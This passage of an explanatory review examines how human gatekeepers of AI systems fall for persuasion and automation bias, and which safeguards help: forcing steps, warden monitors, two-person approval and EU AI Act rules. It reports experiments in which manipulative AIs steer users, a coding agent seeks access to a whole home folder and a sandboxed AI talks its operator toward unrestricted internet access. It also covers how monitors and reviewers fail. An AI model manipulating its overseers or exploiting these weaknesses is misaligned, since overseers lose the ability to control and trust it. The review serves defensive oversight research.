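*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches the threshold model. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a wrong decision. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, and they gave its estimate almost as much weight as their own first one. But in about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert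 moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side.

The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the risk must have been higher when the AI's estimate was wrong. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

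General training seems to protect only weakly against flawed advice. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of it and still did much worse when the advice was flawed. More specific warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, those who saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored higher than those who saw the recommendation alone.

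The effect of real stakes is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically let an experiment end in disaster. In the puzzle experiments, small payments combined with quick feedback only partly protected people from a chatbot's wrong answers.

Feedback matters a great deal for people who work with the same AI for a long time. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, mostly with undergraduates, who answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers varied how often the adviser was right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they evidently hadn't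 learned to distrust a model that was always wrong.

A good track record can make a later error more dangerous. In the first experiment, 24 people had four conversations with a model that was right every time. It then argued for a false answer to a question they were unsure about, and 96% of them adopted it. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance on similar questions. Participants were also bad at working out why a model had been wrong. Those whose model had been wrong every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. An overseer who makes the same mistake might report a bug when the system is trying to get something past the gate.

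Many overseers rely on the AI to explain its own work, even though they could check it some other way. The consultants in the Boston Consulting Group study that Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* did this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both effects would weaken a gate where only the agent understands the change.

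The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that it made the pathology experts rely more on the AI. It didn't make them cross to the wrong side of the threshold more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. In the puzzle experiments, a 30-second limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice. Still, laboratory time limits don't reproduce a never-ending backlog. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review, and lists alert fatigue as a predictable weakness of human oversight.

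These pressures affect some gates much more than others. A committee that reviews a model's release has expertise, colleagues and perhaps several weeks, but it relies on long explanations and may not learn for months whether it was right. A developer at a permission prompt can often check a command in a minute, but has to do so sixty times a day and usually alone. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about which decisions are most exposed.

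## Safeguards for gatekeepers and the evidence for them

An organisation can make a gatekeeper more reliable by restricting what the AI writes, helping the gatekeeper judge it, or making the decision depend less on one person. Researchers have tested the second approach most directly, though nearly always on members of the public. The evidence for organisational rules comes almost entirely from other fields, such as nursing and pollution control.

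### Changing what the gatekeeper reads

Some evidence supports limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages. An AI restricted to a human debater's pace and message length lost about a third of its persuasive effect. However, it also made only about a third as many factual claims, and a reviewer may need some of the claims it left out. A sensible limit would probably apply only to the agent's case for approval, so the reviewer could still look at the code and test results. Instructing the AI to argue truthfully also helped in the conspiracy experiments, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

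Even in a short conversation, the AI can answer each doubt as it comes up. In Hackenburg's larger study of AI persuaders, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single fixed message. Replacing the conversation with a fixed text would therefore remove about 29% to 34% of the effect (1 − 1/1.41 and 1 − 1/1.52).

A fixed form can also leave out the AI's recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without it.

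In the hospital example, the form could list the files changed and any new permissions, and the software could fill it in without relying on the agent's description. The engineer would then see the new access rule even if the agent's summary left it out. But a form only covers what its designer thought of, so a gatekeeper with an unexpected question still has to ask someone. Flags may also offer less protection if the AI chooses which to raise.

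Making agents seem less human would probably do little to reduce deference, because people who see more of a mind in a chatbot don't follow its factual advice more often. It might help when a system asks for something on its own behalf, since pity was the most common reason people gave for leaving the Nao robot on. However, a businesslike manner beforehand made no clear difference to whether people left it on.

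### Labels, warnings and training

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Disclosure may be worthwhile for its own sake, but it doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved people by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everybody believed the label.

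Labelling a chatbot as AI adds little, because people already know what they are talking to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Support for the policy the chatbot argued for rose by about 13 points with or without a label. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more.

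A gatekeeper always knows that the agent is an AI, so a useful disclosure would state the agent's goal. A company can disclose that it told a chatbot to sell something, but nobody is in a position to disclose a goal that training produced without anyone intending it.

A general warning avoids this problem. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

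The warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. But everyone who read it was about to meet a persuader, so the experiments don't show whether it would also make people reject good advice. They also didn't test repeated warnings. An engineer who sees the same warning every morning will probably stop reading it, as people do with computer security warnings.

Training could go further by exposing people to a weakened form of an argument, which should prepare them for the full-strength one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces this approach to the psychologist William McGuire, who in 1961 compared resistance to persuasion with vaccination. Researchers have since shown 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

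This kind of training seems to help people recognise manipulation more than it helps them judge what is true. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which training made people better at spotting emotional manipulation, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

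In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Those given no help resisting the steering followed the steered recommendations 72% of the time. Two groups that were first briefed on the manipulative patterns followed the recommendations about 60% of the time. With only 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

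Professionals don't necessarily respond better to brief instruction. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports that when police professionals were told to concentrate on the evidence, or to look for facts that would prove them wrong, their judgements of the case remained as biased as before. The police professionals did propose more objective next steps, which could still help a gatekeeper who has time to carry them out.

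### Deciding before seeing the answer

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. The idea is that people who have started to think for themselves will notice when the machine's answer differs from their own.

In the best-known test with AI, from 2021, people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right three times in four made suggestions and explained them. Some saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

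| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, its help lowered people's scores by 41 points, and the forcing steps recovered 19 of them. Overall scores were almost equal with and without the forcing steps, so people who went through one must have done roughly five points worse when the AI was right. That trade is usually worthwhile for a gatekeeper, because wrong approvals tend to do more harm than wrong refusals.

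Gatekeepers may be unwilling to use the most effective safeguards. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the most frustrating. Most Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, so they would probably turn off a more annoying version too unless an employer enforced it.

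Newer results are also less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias.

Deciding first also requires the person to be able to decide alone, and nobody can judge a 4,000-line change without reading something about it. A reviewer can still write down what they expect before opening the agent's summary. The hospital engineer, for example, could list the parts of the software that a faster search should change. Access to patient records wouldn't be on her list, so she would have a reason to ask about it.

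### A second AI that watches the first

An AI monitor can read a whole conversation without tiring and alert the user when they need help. In AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog barks when the monitor detects possible manipulation, names the type of manipulation and asks the user a question. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tests a "warden" that reads the conversation and sends the user private notes but can't block anything. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) presents DISARM, an interface that highlights manipulative phrases and explains what hidden aim they may serve.

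| Study | People compared | Outcome | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 60 | Followed the chatbot's steered recommendations | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 120 | Decided as the manipulative AI wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | Average shift towards the AI's hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

The figure for AI Watchdog comes from a version whose warnings people could dismiss. When people had to write a reply before continuing, they followed the recommendations 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may take attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

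The DISARM interface took its labels from the manipulative agent's own plan, which set out each tactic before the agent wrote. No real monitor could count on seeing such a plan. When the researchers tried an independent AI classifier instead, it agreed with human labellers hardly more than chance. Two human labellers agreed with each other only moderately. The 78% reduction is therefore an estimate of what a very good detector might achieve.

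The warden provides the more realistic test because it saw only the conversation. It was also a weaker model than the one it watched, which matters because developers may trust their most capable model least. In the scenario most like a permission prompt, a coding agent tried to get access to the user's entire home folder, and the warden cut its success rate by 39 percentage points. When the AI promoted the weaker of two job candidates, the warden cut its success rate by 19 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

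Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 14 scenarios in which other language models played the people. In one, a sandboxed AI asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Across all 14, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how a human operator would behave.

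The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, its presence made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. Whether that is a price worth paying depends on *h*, the share of conversations in which the AI is manipulating the user. If a wrong decision is equally bad in either case, the warden breaks even when

*h* × 35.0 = (1 − *h*) × 8.6

which gives an *h* of about 20%. Manipulation is surely much rarer than that at most gates. If it happened in one conversation in 1,000, each error the warden prevented would have to be about 245 times as serious as each good decision it spoiled. That is plausible when the decision is whether to release a model, but not when an agent wants to rename a file. The 8.6 points may overstate the cost, because people whom the warden alarmed about an honest coding agent usually offered it narrower access instead of refusing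 outright.

A helper that people trust too much can itself mislead them. In AI Watchdog, dismissible warnings changed people's decisions without making them better at noticing manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so people may have just deferred to the warnings. The warnings were wrong fairly often. They appeared for about four of the 18 messages that weren't meant to be manipulative and failed to appear for about one of the ten that were.

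Gatekeepers might also take a monitor's silence as approval. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative AI when they should leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor is a second persuader, and want independent auditors to check it. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when the monitor misleads the user. A monitor built on the same model as the agent could also accept the same false arguments.

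### Changing who decides, and when

Under the AI-box rules, the gatekeeper had to decide alone, within a few hours, and with no procedure to follow. A real organisation can change all three conditions, but the rules it might adopt have hardly been tested against an AI in published studies.

Two-person approval is the most familiar rule, but it can fail when the first reviewer influences the second. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children. Where the rules required a second nurse to check, one nearly always did. But the check was independent only about 1% of the time, because the first nurse usually told the second what to expect. These non-independent checks made little difference to errors. Two reviewers add little safety if they share the same mistake, so the second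 should examine the change before seeing the first reviewer's opinion.

Two people should have to agree before an AI gets more access, but either of them alone should be able to stop the AI. A needless halt normally wastes some computing time and causes some annoyance.

Another option is to have one person question the AI and a colleague who never talks to it decide from the evidence. Forensic science shows why this might help. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had judged to match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five changed their answer. Withholding that story would have prevented this. However, the person who questions the AI may be persuaded and pass its argument on, so it would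 be better for them to hand over test results than a recommendation.

Delay gives people time to check and to cool down. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimated that making buyers wait a few days reduces gun homicides by about 17%. This evidence concerns impulsive acts, and approving a release is seldom impulsive. Persuasion also doesn't wear off overnight. Hackenburg's larger study still found 36% to 42% of the effect a month later. A waiting period would therefore have to work mainly by giving colleagues time to examine the case. A waiting period should never apply to a decision to halt.

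Rotating gatekeepers stops them from growing too close to one system, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants may have done within a month. Indirect evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assigning different people.

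Rotating gatekeepers means losing some of the experience they build up in the job. If some people are consistently easier to persuade than others, rotation also gives the AI more chances to encounter one of them.

Gatekeepers can guard against arguments that shift their standards by writing down their criteria before the AI makes its case. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that people choosing a police chief redefined the qualifications to suit the male candidate. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to the qualifications before learning which candidate was a man. Medical trials suggest that such commitments can make a large difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease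 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their outcomes in advance, two of 25 did, though other things about the trials had also changed.

Criteria can't anticipate everything, so somebody must be able to revise them, and whoever does is also a gatekeeper. An AI that can't meet the criteria might persuade people that the criteria are out of date, and sometimes it will be right. Changes should therefore apply only to later requests, so that nobody can change the criteria to suit the request they are deciding.

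### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess people for loans. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
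- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

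These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the gates at an AI company, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and a coding agent's permission prompt isn't normally a high-risk use.

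The article's weakest assumption is that knowing about automation bias helps people resist it. Skitka's students knew their computer made mistakes but usually followed its wrong instructions. The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

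1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't, even with explanations or training.
3. The rules therefore don't prevent the harms that justified them.
4. They do make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person in charge.
5. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the agency and the vendor escape it.

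If Green is right, requiring a human overseer can be worse than not requiring one, because a regulator who would have rejected an algorithm may accept it if a human oversees it. The same could happen inside an AI company if it counted human approval as a strong barrier in a safety case without measuring how strong it was. Such a barrier can be weak, as shown by the finding that only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

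Defenders of oversight can reply that the second step is too general, because how well people catch errors depends heavily on the design of the task. In the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often when a forcing step came before the AI's wrong suggestion. Article 14 also doesn't rely on the overseer alone, since the Act separately requires risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. And someone needs the authority to stop a system that fails in a way its designers didn't foresee.

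In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and concludes that institutions should be built to distrust them, for example by limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together.

Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. This seems like the right test, and supporters of Article 14 could accept it. The dispute is about whether the law should presume oversight works until somebody shows it doesn't.

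An AI company could estimate how often its reviewers catch bad requests by planting requests that it knows are bad. Airports routinely test screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The planted requests would take up some of the reviewers' time, and reviewers might start to treat anything strange as a test, but the company could include the estimated catch rate in its safety case.

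### Company thresholds for manipulation

AI companies also write rules about how persuasive a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed these rules in opposite directions.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to what people feared in the AI-box game. The April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI now reserves the framework for risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, its guidance on model behaviour, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

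OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework still lists harmful manipulation as a risk, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. But OpenAI removed the threshold that had tied a model's persuasive ability to specific safeguards.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the level for manipulation if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Reaching a critical level triggers a review of the safety case before the company releases the model. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, provide the kind of evidence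 needed to apply the manipulation threshold.

OpenAI's approach has some merit. Persuasive ability is hard to translate into expected deaths or damage, and the eight-week field experiment suggests that a model can be very persuasive in the laboratory but have little effect in ordinary use. A threshold based on laboratory scores could therefore require heavy safeguards for little benefit.

That argument is much weaker for gatekeepers, because they can't ignore the AI and a single mistake may be enough to cause harm. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold doesn't fit them well either, because it concerns people who misuse a model against others. The framework separately covers models that might undermine human control, but it defines that risk by a model's ability to reason about its situation and act stealthily. Neither company seems to have published a limit on how often a model may talk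 the company's own reviewers into wrongly approving something.
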